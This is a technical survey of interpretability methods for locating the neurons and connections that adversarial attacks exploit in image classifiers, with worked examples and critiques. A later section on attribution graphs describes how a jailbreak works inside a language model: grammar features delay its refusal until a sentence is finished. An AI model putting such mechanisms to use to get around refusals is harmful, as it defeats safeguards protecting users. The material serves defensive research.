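If a neuron's benign band runs from 5 to 7 and its adversarial band from 1 to 2, the gap is 2 − 5 = −3, and the minus sign marks the neuron as inhibited. If the adversarial band ran from 4 to 6, the bands would overlap and the gap would be zero, even though the middle of the band would still have fallen by 1. The sign is a safer guide than a neuron's position in the plot, because the diagram explaining the method puts excited neurons on the left, while in an example of planes misclassified as cars, the neuron at the far left is the most inhibited.

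Quadrupling the number of images makes a confidence interval about half as wide, so two intervals that overlap with 100 images may separate with 1,000. The gaps between intervals are therefore comparable across pairs of classes only if the intervals are computed from similar numbers of images.

The adversarial band probably comes from benign images of the target class, although its name suggests attacked images. In the plane example, Li and colleagues describe one band as images of planes and the other as images of the car class. For cars misclassified as planes, the order of the neurons is reversed. With benign images this has to happen, because swapping the two classes swaps the bands and flips the sign of every gap. With attacked images the reversal would be exact only if attacked planes activated every neuron as real cars do, and attacked cars as real planes do. A strong attack might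 come close to that, so the reversal supports the benign-image reading but does not prove it.

If that reading is right, the band gap measures how two classes differ in a network that has not been attacked, so it would be the same for PGD, the fast gradient method or no attack. Band gaps therefore could not show whether different attacks make different neurons vulnerable, as one of the two experts who tried the system suspected, though he did not expect large differences within one network.

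In the six-channel example, such a score would be zero for channel E, which does more than any other channel to make the weak attack succeed. Multiplying each channel's difference in activation between target and source images by its weight in the margin gives 2.8 for A, 2.5 for D and 1.0 for B, but E gets zero because its activation is 1 on both classes. The class difference is still useful as a baseline. If a neuron's effect under attack is much larger than its class difference, the attack is producing activity that real images of the target class don't produce.

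Li and colleagues note that the two classes have different weights, and they appear to multiply each band by the weight for its own class. A neuron can then have a gap even if its activation does not change. If its activation lies between 5 and 7 on both classes, and its weight is 1 for planes and 0.2 for cars, the bands run from 5 to 7 and from 1 to 1.4. The gap is −3.6, larger than in the first example. Li and colleagues treat the sorting as equivalent to replacing each benign activation with the adversarial one and measuring the change in probability. But that replacement changes only the activation and leaves both weights as they were, as in the formula for the effect on the margin.

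The researcher can fix both problems by building one band from benign images of the source class and the other from attacked versions of the same images, then multiplying both bands by the weight in the margin. The gap between the bands then depends on the attack and is zero for any neuron the attack does not affect.

### Vulnerability maps

The second measure in Li and colleagues' system starts from the image. They cut small patches out of the adversarial image and paste them one at a time into the benign image, producing a vulnerability map that shows where the patches do the most damage.

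1. Run the benign image through the network and note the probabilities of the benign and adversarial classes.
2. Choose a pixel, and replace the square patch around it with the same patch from the adversarial image.
3. Run the altered image through the network and note how far the benign class's probability has fallen and the adversarial class's has risen.
4. Store the two changes at that pixel, one in each of two maps.
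5. Restore the benign image and move on to the next pixel.

The printed version of this procedure has the signs wrong in both maps. Its comments describe a decrease in the benign probability and an increase in the adversarial one, but its formulas subtract in the opposite order. The correct formulas are

benign map = benign probability before the swap − benign probability after it

adversarial map = adversarial probability after the swap − adversarial probability before it

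The printed formulas have their signs reversed. If a swap lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.95 to 0.70 and raises that of "dog" from 0.03 to 0.25, the maps should hold 0.25 and 0.22, but the formulas give −0.25 and −0.22. Code that followed them and kept the highest values would highlight the parts of the image where the attack has the least effect. The published maps highlight plausible places such as the cat's face, so the system probably has the signs right.

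To turn a map into a score for each neuron, Li and colleagues keep only the most vulnerable pixels, the top 20% by default. They find the region each neuron responds to by enlarging its grid to the size of the picture and keeping the positions above a threshold. The score is the intersection over union, meaning the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one. If the neuron's region has 30 pixels, the vulnerable region has 40, and they share 20, then the union has 30 + 40 − 20 = 50 pixels and the score is 20/50 = 0.4.

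Of the scores described so far, only this one shows where in the picture the damage occurs, and it is the one that identified neuron 403. But it measures only the overlap between two regions. If the cat's face is vulnerable, a neuron that responds to it gets a high score even if the attack doesn't change the strength of its response, or if the neuron has no weight for either class. The score also penalises small regions. A neuron whose region has 8 pixels, all of them inside the vulnerable 40, gets 8/40 = 0.2, half the score of the neuron above, which responds partly to harmless areas. It is sensible to read the overlap together with the neuron's effect on the margin or its position-by-position sensitivity.

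The computing time depends mainly on how many times the network has to run. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels, so a map with one patch per pixel takes 1,024 runs, or about 3 seconds on an ordinary processor and 0.3 seconds on a graphics card. An image of 224 by 224 pixels takes 50,176 runs. For 266 images from Places365, Li and colleagues needed more than 13 million runs, which took about three hours, or roughly 40 seconds per image. They stored the results so that the system can display a map in about 0.003 seconds. Moving the patch two pixels at a time cuts the number of runs to a quarter, and they report that the map looks much the same.

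A more serious limitation is that the method swaps one patch at a time. A network might recognise a car as long as it detects either of two wheels. Swapping the patch over either wheel alone would then change nothing, because the other would still be intact. Both wheels would look safe on the map, even though swapping both together would make the network misclassify the car. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which one of their experts also raised. They suggest swapping random combinations of patches and dividing the change in probability evenly among the swapped patches, but this would need many more runs and they have not tested it.

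Measuring probabilities can also hide damage. With only two classes, a swap that moves the margin from −10 to −4 lowers the probability of the benign class from 99.995% to 98.2%, while a swap that moves it from −1 to +1 lowers the probability from 73% to 27%. The first swap shifts the margin three times as far, yet it would barely show on the map. Recording the change in the margin at each pixel avoids this and requires no extra computation.

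### The smallest change that would flip the answer

All the scores above depend on an attack or on a comparison between classes. Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, ask instead how far a neuron's output would have to move, with all the others held fixed, for the network to change its answer. In the layer that feeds the class scores there is a direct formula:

required change = (score of the source class − score of the target class) / (weight for the target class − weight for the source class)

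The numerator is the negative of the margin, and the denominator is the neuron's weight in the margin. A smaller required change means a more sensitive neuron, so this scale runs opposite to Zhang and colleagues' sensitivity. With more than two classes, the researcher repeats the calculation for each wrong class and keeps the smallest change.

In the six-channel example, the numerator is 3.5 for the source images. To change the answer, D must rise by 3.5/0.5 = 7, from 1 to 8. E must rise by 8.75, A must fall by 8.75 and B must fall by 17.5. No change in C or F can alter the answer. D ranks first, as it does under the strong attack, and A and E tie for second.

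Half of these changes cannot happen. A has an activation of 8, so a fall of 8.75 would take it below zero, which a rectifier does not allow. Even with A at zero, the margin would be −0.3 and the classification still correct. B would have to fall from 6 to −11.5, which is also impossible. A rise can be impossible too, if no image excites the neuron that strongly. The researcher can therefore mark falls below zero as impossible and divide each required rise by the standard deviation of the neuron's activation across images. A required rise of 7 is much more worrying in a neuron whose activation varies by 4 from image to image than in one that varies by 0.5.

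Suri and Evans tested whether the score is related to real attacks. For each image, they picked a sensitive neuron, worked out what the network's output would be if that neuron changed by the required amount, and searched for a small change to the image that produced this output. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 8/255 per pixel value, targeting the most sensitive neuron fooled the network on 34.1% of images. Trying each of the 16 most sensitive neurons in turn raised this to 99.9%, the same as full PGD. On an ordinary ImageNet network with a limit of 4/255, targeting a single neuron fooled the network on 98.1% of images.

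These results are less direct evidence about single neurons than the title suggests. The attack aims at the output that a change in one neuron would produce, but it may reach that output by changing many other neurons instead. Results from two adversarially trained networks support this suspicion. The attack succeeded less often as the required change grew, as expected, but only for roughly the first 400 of the 512 neurons. The remaining neurons hardly vary over the whole data set, so no image is likely to change them by the required amount, yet the attack often found adversarial images when it aimed at them.

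The most sensitive neurons, those with a low required change, also seem to be the ones the network relies on most for its correct answers. When Suri and Evans removed the 20% most sensitive neurons, accuracy fell by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3. Removing nearly half of the neurons, starting with the least sensitive, made almost no difference.

### Scoring whole layers

Where the question is at what depth an attack takes hold, a score for each layer is more useful than thousands of scores for neurons. Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, define a Layer Vulnerability Score. For each input they treat the layer's activations as a list of numbers and calculate

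layer score = size of the change in the list / size of the benign list

where size means the square root of the summed squares. They then average over a batch of inputs. Dividing by the benign size makes layers of different widths comparable.

For the six channels, the benign list (8, 6, 7, 1, 1, 2) has a size of 12.4. The weak attack changes it by 6.5 and the strong attack by 11.6, so the layer scores are 0.52 and 0.93. Like raw change, the layer score counts changes that don't affect the margin, such as the change in F, which supplies 27% of the summed squares under the strong attack.

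Nasir and colleagues give a bound that explains why the score can rise or fall with depth. A layer can enlarge an incoming change by at most its spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch any list of numbers. A layer may therefore amplify the change if its spectral norm is above one, but must shrink it if the norm is below one.

Nasir and colleagues' own network is far smaller than an image classifier. It has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 neurons, and labels network traffic records as normal or malicious. At the start of adversarial training, the second layer had the higher vulnerability score, 0.1715 against 0.1562. After 20 rounds, the first layer had the higher score, 0.1247 against 0.1140. They write that the first layer was more vulnerable throughout, but their starting values contradict this. Scores from different rounds are also hard to compare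 because the attack limit in training grew from 0.015 to 0.3. Attacking every saved version of the network at one fixed strength would isolate the change in the network.

They also used the score in training. Each layer's score had a weight in the loss that started at 1 and was supposed to grow for the more vulnerable layers. Instead, both weights fell steadily to −19.286 and −19.122. A negative weight rewards a high vulnerability score, so the fall in the scores must come from other parts of the training. The final weights are also poor evidence of how vulnerable each layer is. Training ran for about 1,030 batches per round over 20 rounds, and the optimiser moves a weight by about 0.001 per batch if the gradient always points the same way. That alone would take the weight from 1 to about −19.6, whatever the layer's vulnerability.

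### How well two rankings agree

With several scores available, a researcher needs to know whether they pick out the same neurons. Zhang and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation. They sort the neurons once by each score, take the difference d between a neuron's two ranks, and calculate

r = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n³ − n)

where n is the number of neurons. The result is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, and values near zero mean that one order says little about the other.

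They applied it to neuron sensitivity and to importance for the target class, using VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on 200 ImageNet classes, and concluded that the sensitive neurons contribute most to the misclassification. However, the two scores would agree to some extent even if the attack singled out no neurons, because a channel with generally large activations tends to have both larger changes in activation and larger products of activation and weight. Correlating importance with sensitivity to random noise would show how much agreement to expect without an attack.

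The same formula can compare one score at two attack strengths. In the six-channel example, ranking the four channels with nonzero weight by their effect on the margin gives E, D, B, A under the weak attack and D, A, B, E under the strong one. The differences in rank are 2 for A, 0 for B, 1 for D and 3 for E, so the squares add up to 14 and r = 1 − 84/60 = −0.4. The negative value means that the ranking partly reverses between the two strengths, even though this score accounts for the whole error.

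A low correlation may come from having too few images rather than from the attack strength. To check, the images can be split into two random halves and the neurons ranked separately in each at the same strength. If the two rankings disagree, there are too few images to support a ranking, and a list of the top ten neurons will change with the next batch of images.

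## Tracing the connections an attack uses

A ranking of neurons does not show how the disturbance spreads from one layer to the next. If a neuron near the end of the network that normally responds to an armadillo's scales also responds to an attacked picture of a panda, the researcher has to find the earlier neurons that caused the response. Massif and Bluff measure the signal on each connection separately, while AEVis looks for a small set of neurons that can reproduce the whole prediction.

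### Influence

The measure in Massif and Bluff comes from Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Summit*, a tool for seeing how an unattacked network recognises a class. It relies on the way a convolutional layer adds up its inputs. Each filter has a separate slice of weights for every channel in the layer before. The network runs each slice over its own channel and adds the resulting grids together:

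input to neuron j = (channel 1 ∗ slice 1) + (channel 2 ∗ slice 2) + … + a constant

Here ∗ stands for convolution. The influence of one earlier neuron on neuron j depends only on that neuron's term in the sum. In Bluff, Das and colleagues calculate this influence as follows.

1. Take the earlier neuron's full grid for one image.
2. Run the matching slice of the later neuron's filter over it.
3. Keep the highest value in the resulting grid.
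4. Repeat this for every image in the set and take the median.

For example, suppose the earlier neuron's grid has the rows (0, 2, 0), (0, 4, 1) and (0, 0, 0), and the slice has the rows (0.5, −1) and (1, 0.5). At the top right, the slice covers the values 2, 0, 4 and 1, which gives 2(0.5) + 0(−1) + 4(1) + 1(0.5) = 5.5. The other three positions give 0, −4 and 1, so the influence is 5.5.

Hohman and colleagues could have added up the values in the grid instead, which here would give 2.5. They chose the maximum because a sum may reflect how many places in the image contain a feature, and they wanted to know how strongly the feature appears.

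Summit counts the images in which an earlier neuron is among the five with the most influence on the later one, whereas Bluff takes the median influence across images. Bluff compares sets of different sizes, and a count would favour the larger set. A connection that reaches the top five in half of the images would score 650 in a set of 1,300 but only 450 in a set of 900. Dividing by the number of images would fix this, but a count also ignores how strong the influence is. If an attack doubles the influence of a connection that was already in the top five for every image, the median doubles but the count stays the same.

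A network has too many connections to draw them all. In each layer, Bluff keeps the 10 most active neurons for the source class, 10 for the target class and 5 for each of the 10 attack strengths, at most 70 in total. Two neighbouring layers could still have 70 × 70 = 4,900 connections between them, so Bluff draws each connection with a width proportional to its influence to make the strongest ones stand out.

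Summit shortens the list with Personalized PageRank, an algorithm that gives a neuron a high score if it is often among the most active or has strong connections from other high-scoring neurons. InceptionV1 has parallel branches, where a signal may take two steps between one displayed layer and the next. Summit gives such a route the weight of its weaker step.

Massif, by Das and colleagues, builds one Summit graph from benign images and another from attacked images, then merges them. In their example, an attack makes the network classify pandas as armadillos, and a neuron for bumpy textures responds only to the attacked images. The graph connects this neuron to four in the previous layer. One responds to black circles and is active with or without the attack. The other three respond to spider legs, a granular texture and a white dog's face. They are active only under attack, so they are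 more likely to cause the bumpy-texture neuron's response.

### What influence leaves out

Influence largely misses inhibition, where activity in one neuron reduces the response of another. Activations are never negative after the rectifier, so only negative weights can produce a negative contribution. Taking the maximum discards that contribution whenever the grid has a higher value elsewhere, as with the −4 in the example above. If every weight in a slice is negative, the influence cannot rise above zero, however strongly the connection suppresses the later neuron. Das and colleagues note that signals accumulate only through positive weights and regard this as a way to filter out unimportant connections.

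An attack can still work through an inhibitory connection. Suppose a neuron receives input from neuron P with weight 2 and neuron Q with weight −1. On the benign image, P's activation is 3 and Q's is 1, so the neuron's input is 6 − 1 = 5. The attack leaves P unchanged and raises Q to 6, so the input falls to 6 − 6 = 0 and the neuron is silenced. Q causes the whole fall, but its influence is −1 before the attack and −6 after it, so its connection never appears among the strongest.

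In Massif, Das and colleagues explain a neuron's suppression by the loss of signals from earlier neurons that the attack has also suppressed. That explanation would be wrong in the example with P and Q. Bluff does highlight "inhibited" connections, but "inhibited" there means only that the signal is weaker under attack.

Another drawback of influence is that the maxima for different earlier neurons may lie at different positions. Two neurons can each have a high influence on a third without adding to its input at the same position, so their influences do not sum to its activation.

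A researcher can avoid both problems by choosing the position where the later neuron changed most and recording every earlier neuron's contribution there, with its sign. Subtracting each benign contribution from its adversarial counterpart gives changes that add up exactly to the change in the later neuron's input. In the example, P's contribution changes by 0 and Q's by −5, which accounts for the fall from 5 to 0.

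Even then, the result covers only a single step through the network. A neuron like F in the six-channel example has no weight in the margin, so a strong signal into it contributes nothing to the error.

### Datapaths

AEVis starts from the prediction. Cao and colleagues look for the set S of feature maps (channels) that minimises

(p(x) − p(x; S))² + λ|S|

where p(x) is the full network's prediction for image x, p(x; S) is the prediction when only the maps in S are active, and |S| is the number of maps in the set. The first term penalises a change in the prediction and the second penalises every map kept. The number λ sets the price of each map.

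Suppose the full network gives "panda" a probability of 0.90 and λ is 0.01. The table compares three possible sets.

| Maps kept | Probability of "panda" | Cost of the changed prediction | Cost of the maps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.0025 | 0.03 | 0.0325 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The set of three has the lowest total, so it becomes the datapath, although only the set of five preserves the prediction exactly. The choice depends on λ. At λ = 0.001, the totals for one, three and five maps are 0.091, 0.0055 and 0.005, so the set of five is chosen. At λ = 0.05, they are 0.14, 0.1525 and 0.25, so the single map is chosen even though it loses a third of the probability. A datapath is therefore hard to interpret without knowing λ and how much of the probability the chosen maps preserve.

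The same calculation works for the six-channel example if it has only two classes and λ is 0.01. On the source images, channel A alone gives the source class a probability of 0.961, against 0.971 for all six channels, so the datapath is A. After the strong attack, D alone gives the target class a probability of 0.971, against 0.964 for all six, so the datapath is D. Comparing the two datapaths correctly identifies A and D as the channels with the largest effects on the margin, but leaves out B and E, which together contributed 1.4 points of the margin's 6.8-point rise.

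### Replacing the choice with gates

Trying every set is impossible in a real network. A layer of 20 maps has about a million possible subsets, and a layer of 512 has about 10¹⁵⁴. Cao and colleagues therefore give each map a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its activation. A gate of 1 leaves the map fully active, and a gate of 0 turns it off. The size term becomes the sum of the gates. Because a small change in a gate produces a small change in the objective, gradient descent can adjust all the gates together, as it adjusts weights in training. Finding the datapaths usually takes a few minutes.

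This is called a continuous relaxation, and it solves a slightly different problem. A gate of 0.3 means the prediction needs some of a map's signal, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off to turn the gates into a list of maps.

The 2018 version of AEVis used a faster method. Liu and colleagues calculated the gradients once, with every map active, and estimated the loss of probability from partly closing the gates as

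p(x) − p(x; z) ≈ the sum over all maps of (1 − gate) × activation × gradient

This estimate can be poor when the network is very confident. The probability is then close to 1 and its gradient close to zero, so even an essential map can seem to make little difference.

They also solved the problem one layer at a time, keeping the other layers complete, and then combined the selected maps. This does not guarantee that the prediction stays the same when every layer is reduced at once. The 2020 version selects maps across the whole network and replaces the original size penalty, λ|S|², with λ|S| to speed up the search.

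### Interchangeable neurons

One image can have several equally good datapaths. Cao and colleagues showed this in a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. They extracted two datapaths for the same picture of a deer, and each contained a different map for detecting a deer's head. Either map was sufficient to detect the head, so chance determined which one appeared.

They call the two datapaths equally good because their total costs differ by less than 0.127. Whether that difference is small depends on λ and the number of maps. In the panda calculation above, the three sets contain one, three and five maps, yet their costs are all within 0.127 of one another.

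Neurons can also be interchangeable even when they detect different things. After the weak attack in the six-channel example, D adds 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the margin and E adds 5 × 0.4 = 2. Swapping one for the other in any datapath leaves the prediction unchanged, although only D normally responds to the target class.

This is a serious problem when comparing two images. If the datapath for the benign panda happens to contain one ear detector and the datapath for the adversarial panda another, the attack seems to have diverted the signal when it may not have. The same chance differences can hide the point where the adversarial panda's datapath meets that of a real monkey.

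The 2020 version adds a penalty for differences between datapaths. Cao and colleagues first tried to optimise the datapaths of all the images together, but found it difficult to preserve every image's predicted class. They now extract one datapath first, for instance that of the adversarial image, and then add a term to the cost for each later image:

γ × (distance from each datapath already extracted)

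The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the gates, and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose maps M and N are interchangeable and the first datapath contains M. If the second datapath also contains M, the distance is zero. If it contains N, two gates differ by 1 and the distance is √2, or about 1.41. With γ = 0.01, this adds 0.014 to the objective being minimised, so the search selects M.

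But the penalty also affects maps that aren't interchangeable. If N fits the second image better, but by less than 0.014, the search still chooses M. The method then reports a shared neuron even though the two images depend on different ones. The result can also depend on the order of extraction, since only the first datapath is extracted without the penalty. Repeating the extraction in another order, and with γ set to zero, would show which shared maps depend on these choices.

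### How often the datapaths diverge and merge

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent record of the correct datapath for an image. They therefore tested their method by how often it found the steady drift from the source image's datapath towards a target image's.

They attacked ResNet-101 with an iterative fast gradient method. One set of images covered ten ImageNet classes, and another had ten images from each of 100 classes. For each wrong class that the network produced, they sampled 20 benign images. They then compared the datapath of each misclassified adversarial image with those of its benign original and each of the 20 target images. At every layer they calculated

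difference = distance from the source datapath − distance from the target datapath

A positive difference means the adversarial datapath is closer to the target datapath at that layer. The pattern counts as present only if the difference rises at each of the last eight layers and is larger at the final layer than anywhere else in the network.

The top-K score is the average number of times the pattern appears among the K target images whose datapaths are most like the adversarial one, so the maximum score is K. The comparison method is distillation guided routing, an earlier technique that also learns a gate for each map. The results for the 100 classes are below.

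| Score | Highest possible | Distillation guided routing | AEVis, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.042 |
| Top-3 | 3 | 0.064 | 0.123 |
| Top-5 | 5 | 0.123 | 0.209 |

AEVis finds the pattern almost four times as often as the earlier method for the most similar target image, and 1.7 times as often for the top five. But in all three rows, the AEVis score is only about 4% of its maximum. Results vary more across the ten classes. The highest top-5 score, 0.647 for pizza, is only 13% of the maximum.

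A rate of 4% establishes little, because a weak tendency to move towards the target, with many reversals, could produce it. If the difference were equally likely to rise or fall at each layer, it would rise eight times in a row in 1 case in 256, or 0.4%. If it rose two times out of three, it would do so in (2/3)⁸, or 3.9%, of cases. Both figures assume that the layers are independent, which real layers are not.

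The higher score also doesn't prove that the 2020 datapaths are more accurate. The penalty changes the distances the test measures, and Cao and colleagues chose the pattern because they expected attacks to produce it. A useful control would replace the adversarial image with another benign image of the source class. The network classifies this image correctly, so the pattern should almost never appear. If it appeared in about 4% of these comparisons too, we could learn nothing about attacks from it.

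### Neurons that the original prediction did not use

A set of neurons can reproduce a prediction without having contributed to it in the full network. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) shows how. Suppose a neuron receives +3 from one earlier neuron and −5 from another. Its total input is −2, so the rectifier sets its output to zero. If the search removes the neuron that sends −5, the silent neuron now has an activation of 3. If this activation supports the predicted class, the search may keep the neuron, even though it did not contribute to the original prediction.

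To show how far this can go, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a deliberately bad search that never removes a neuron while it is silent. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images, keeping 10% of the neurons, and about 69% of those kept had been silent in the full network. With distillation guided routing, the share was about 8% when every gate started at 1. When the gates started at random values, the selected neurons differed more from the originally active ones.

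They did not test AEVis, so its share of silent neurons is unknown. AEVis uses the same kind of gates and also rewards a small set of neurons that preserves the output, so it could have the same problem. One way to check is to see whether each neuron in a datapath was active before the search removed anything.

Khakzar and colleagues propose selecting neurons by their contribution to the output instead. Their simpler measure is the size of activation × gradient, which is always zero for a silent neuron. A more careful version raises the activation from zero to its actual value and averages the gradient along the way, using 50 steps in their experiments. Averaging reduces the problem of a near-zero gradient at the actual value. Neither measure depends on random starting values for gates.

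Li and colleagues object to path tracing more generally, arguing that the methods in AEVis and Bluff are complicated and hard to reproduce or apply to large networks, and that randomness in the calculation may make the interpretation unstable. The point about randomness applies mainly to AEVis, because Bluff's maxima and medians are the same every time once the images and their attacked versions are fixed.

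These objections are partly why Li and colleagues study only the last convolutional layer. A researcher who also needs the earlier layers can measure the instability by extracting the datapath several times from different starting values and calculating the intersection over union of the selected neurons. If two runs on the same image overlap by only 60%, a 60% overlap between the benign and adversarial datapaths is no evidence that the attack changed anything.

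### Contribution analysis

The search for a datapath selects neurons, and the connections between them are added afterwards. AEVis uses a separate step, called contribution analysis, to find what drives a particular neuron. This step uses the same search to find the fewest earlier feature maps that preserve the activation of the chosen map. The earlier maps need not be in the layer immediately before, which is useful in ResNet-101, where some connections skip layers.

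The search gave misleading results when Cao and colleagues tried to preserve the whole grid. A map may respond strongly to several parts of an image, and the parts that the attack did not affect can dominate the result. In one example, the relevant earlier map ranked only third. They therefore let the expert mark an area in the grid, such as the region around a panda's ear, so that the search preserves the activation only there. The relevant map then ranked first. Each analysis takes about five seconds, or less than one second with the less accurate method from 2018.

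The result therefore depends on the area the expert marks. An expert who already suspects the ear will see the neurons that contribute to the ear. Repeating the analysis for a few other areas would show whether the same earlier map ranks first almost everywhere. If it does, it explains little about the ear in particular.

When an attack has silenced a neuron, the neuron has almost no activation to preserve on the adversarial image, and even an empty set of earlier maps might preserve it. The researcher should therefore run the analysis on the benign image, where the neuron responds, and then check which contributing maps changed under attack. This can still miss a neuron like Q in the earlier example, which silences another by inhibiting it, but comparing the signed contributions on the two images would reveal it.

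### Attribution graphs of language models

Language models need a different method because their neurons are hard to name and information moves between words. Most of these models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, then a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's information.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace the MLP neurons with features that are easier to interpret. They train a cross-layer transcoder, an extra network that reads the input to each MLP and predicts the output of that MLP and all later ones. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses only a few of its many features at a time. Replacing the real MLP outputs with its predictions produces a replacement model, which is only a rough copy of the original. Even with the largest transcoder,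 the two models had the same most likely next token on only half of the prompts.

To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the copy by adding back, at each layer, the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* also describes this step. The researchers also fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. The corrected copy then gives the same output as the original on that prompt, and the input to each feature is a sum of signals from earlier features.

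The result is an attribution graph with four kinds of node:

- the tokens of the prompt
- the features active on that prompt
- error nodes, which stand for the part of each MLP output that the transcoder failed to predict
- the most likely next tokens, enough to cover 95% of the probability

Each edge shows the direct effect of one node on another, calculated as the first node's activation times a fixed weight. Unlike influence in Bluff, the effect keeps its sign, so the graph can show inhibition. A long prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers remove the weakest before drawing the graph.

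In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. One of their cases is a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model give an answer it would normally refuse. They found that features that keep a sentence grammatical conflicted with features that lead to a refusal. Once the model had begun to answer, it tended to finish the sentence before refusing. Later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey traced an unsuccessful jailbreak, although the company presents those results as preliminary.

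Comparing a jailbreak's graph with a benign case is harder than comparing an attacked image with its original. An adversarial panda differs from the original by a few brightness levels, and the same neurons process both. A jailbreak usually changes the words, so its graph has different input nodes. The researcher has to write a matching prompt, for example one with the same structure but a harmless request, and some of the differences between the graphs will come from the new wording.

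Researchers outside Anthropic can build these graphs with *circuit-tracer*, a software package for models that already have trained transcoders. It calculates the direct effects, displays the graph in a browser and lets the user adjust a feature's value to see how the output changes.

Because the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, they show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. They will not show the cause of a jailbreak that works by drawing attention away from the harmful part of a request. The error nodes can also carry a large share of the signal, so, as with sparse autoencoders, that share is worth reporting separately for the adversarial prompt and the matching one.

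Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent the steps a network takes, a problem that resembles the one Khakzar and colleagues found in image networks. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small logical network whose true steps were known in advance. The transcoder reproduced the network's behaviour but replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single-step routes. A feature in an early layer can write directly to a later layer, making the features in between unnecessary, and the usual penalty on active features can favour this shortcut.

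The post also reports preliminary evidence that, in real language models, a cross-layer transcoder and separate transcoders for each layer sometimes gave sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. A researcher tracing a jailbreak can therefore build the graph with each method and start the causal tests with the connections that appear in both.

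## Grouping the neurons and drawing the groups

After scoring the neurons and tracing their connections, a researcher may still have several hundred neurons to show. Sorting them into a few groups lets the researcher draw them together, so a reader can see whether an attack mainly silences neurons or activates new ones. A small change in the grouping rule or its cut-off can move a neuron to another group, or even reverse a comparison between two attacks.

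### Suppressed, shared and emphasised neurons

Massif has the simplest rule. Das and colleagues call a neuron suppressed if it is highly active on benign images but not on adversarial ones, emphasised if the reverse is true, and shared if it is highly active on both. They do not say how active a neuron has to be to count as highly active.

The table applies the rule to the six-channel example, counting a channel as highly active if its activation is at least 5. The second column repeats the activations on source images, on target images, after the weak attack and after the strong attack, in that order. The last column uses Bluff's rule, described next.

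| Channel | Activations | Massif, weak attack | Massif, strong attack | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 1, 7, 2 | Shared | Suppressed | Source only |
| B | 6, 1, 2, 1 | Suppressed | Suppressed | Source only |
| C | 7, 7, 7, 7 | Shared | Shared | Both classes |
| D | 1, 6, 4, 7 | No group | Emphasised | Target only |
| E | 1, 1, 5, 2 | Emphasised | No group | Attack-only, weak attack |
| F | 2, 2, 2, 8 | No group | Emphasised | Attack-only, strong attack |

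Under the weak attack, D falls just short of the cut-off and disappears from the picture, although it accounts for 1.5 points of the margin's 4.3-point rise. A cut-off of 4 would emphasise D under both attacks.

Under the strong attack, the emphasised group contains both D and F. Real images of the target class activate D, so its increased activation suggests that the attack imitates that class. F responds to neither class and has no effect on the margin. Massif cannot distinguish D from F because it does not use benign images of the target class.

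Within each group, Massif also sorts neurons by the weakest attack that changes them. In the example, B comes before A among the suppressed channels because the weak attack already silences B. D and F tie at a cut-off of 5, but D comes first at a cut-off of 4. In Massif's panda example, three emphasised neurons in one layer appear in the order "scales", "baskets" and "bumpy texture".

A picture based only on the strong attack leaves out channel E. To avoid such gaps, the researcher can include every neuron that belongs to a group at any tested attack strength.

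### Four groups with the target class included

Bluff does use benign images of the target class. Das and colleagues group the neurons using the lists described earlier, which contain ten neurons per layer for each benign class and five per layer for each attack strength. A neuron belongs to the source class only, the target class only, both classes, or neither. Those in the last group are the attack-only neurons, which appear just on the lists for attacked images.

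In the six-channel example, with a cut-off of 5, this rule separates D, a target neuron, from F, which is attack-only under the strong attack. E is attack-only under the weak attack.

The first three groups depend only on benign images, so they do not show what the attack did. For example, A and B are both source neurons, although the weak attack lowers A by 1 and B by 4. Bluff therefore highlights the neurons with the largest rises and falls separately. Combining the two rules would give more informative labels, such as "source, suppressed" for B and "target, emphasised" for D.

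Bluff's rule establishes only that the attack-only neurons are not among the ten most active for either class. That is weaker than the claim by Das and colleagues in the Bluff paper that images of the two classes do not activate these neurons. In the last of Bluff's nine layers, which has 1,024 channels, a channel could rank eleventh for both snakes, in roughly the top 1%, and still count as attack-only if it ranked fifth under attack.

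### A fixed level or a fixed number of neurons

When neurons are selected by a fixed activation level, such as 5, the size of each group varies with the activity in the layer. Selecting a fixed number of neurons, as in Bluff, keeps the picture to a manageable size, but neurons may be included even if they are barely active.

The six-channel example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the researcher keeps the two most active channels for each set of images. The source list is A and C, and the target list is C and D. The weak attack's list is also A and C, so it has no attack-only channel. The strong attack's list includes F, which is on neither benign list.

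With three channels on each list, F ranks third for the target class because its activation is 2, while the remaining channels have activations of 1. F now counts as a target channel, so the strong attack has no attack-only channel left. E enters the weak attack's list in third place.

| Rule | Attack-only channels, weak attack | Attack-only channels, strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of at least 5 | 1 (E) | 1 (F) |
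| Two most active | 0 | 1 (F) |
| Three most active | 1 (E) | 0 |

The same activations therefore support three different conclusions about which attack relies more on unrelated neurons. Real layers have far more channels, so one place on a list matters less, but Bluff's lists of five and ten are still short. Counting the groups at several cut-offs would show whether a result depends on the choice of cut-off.

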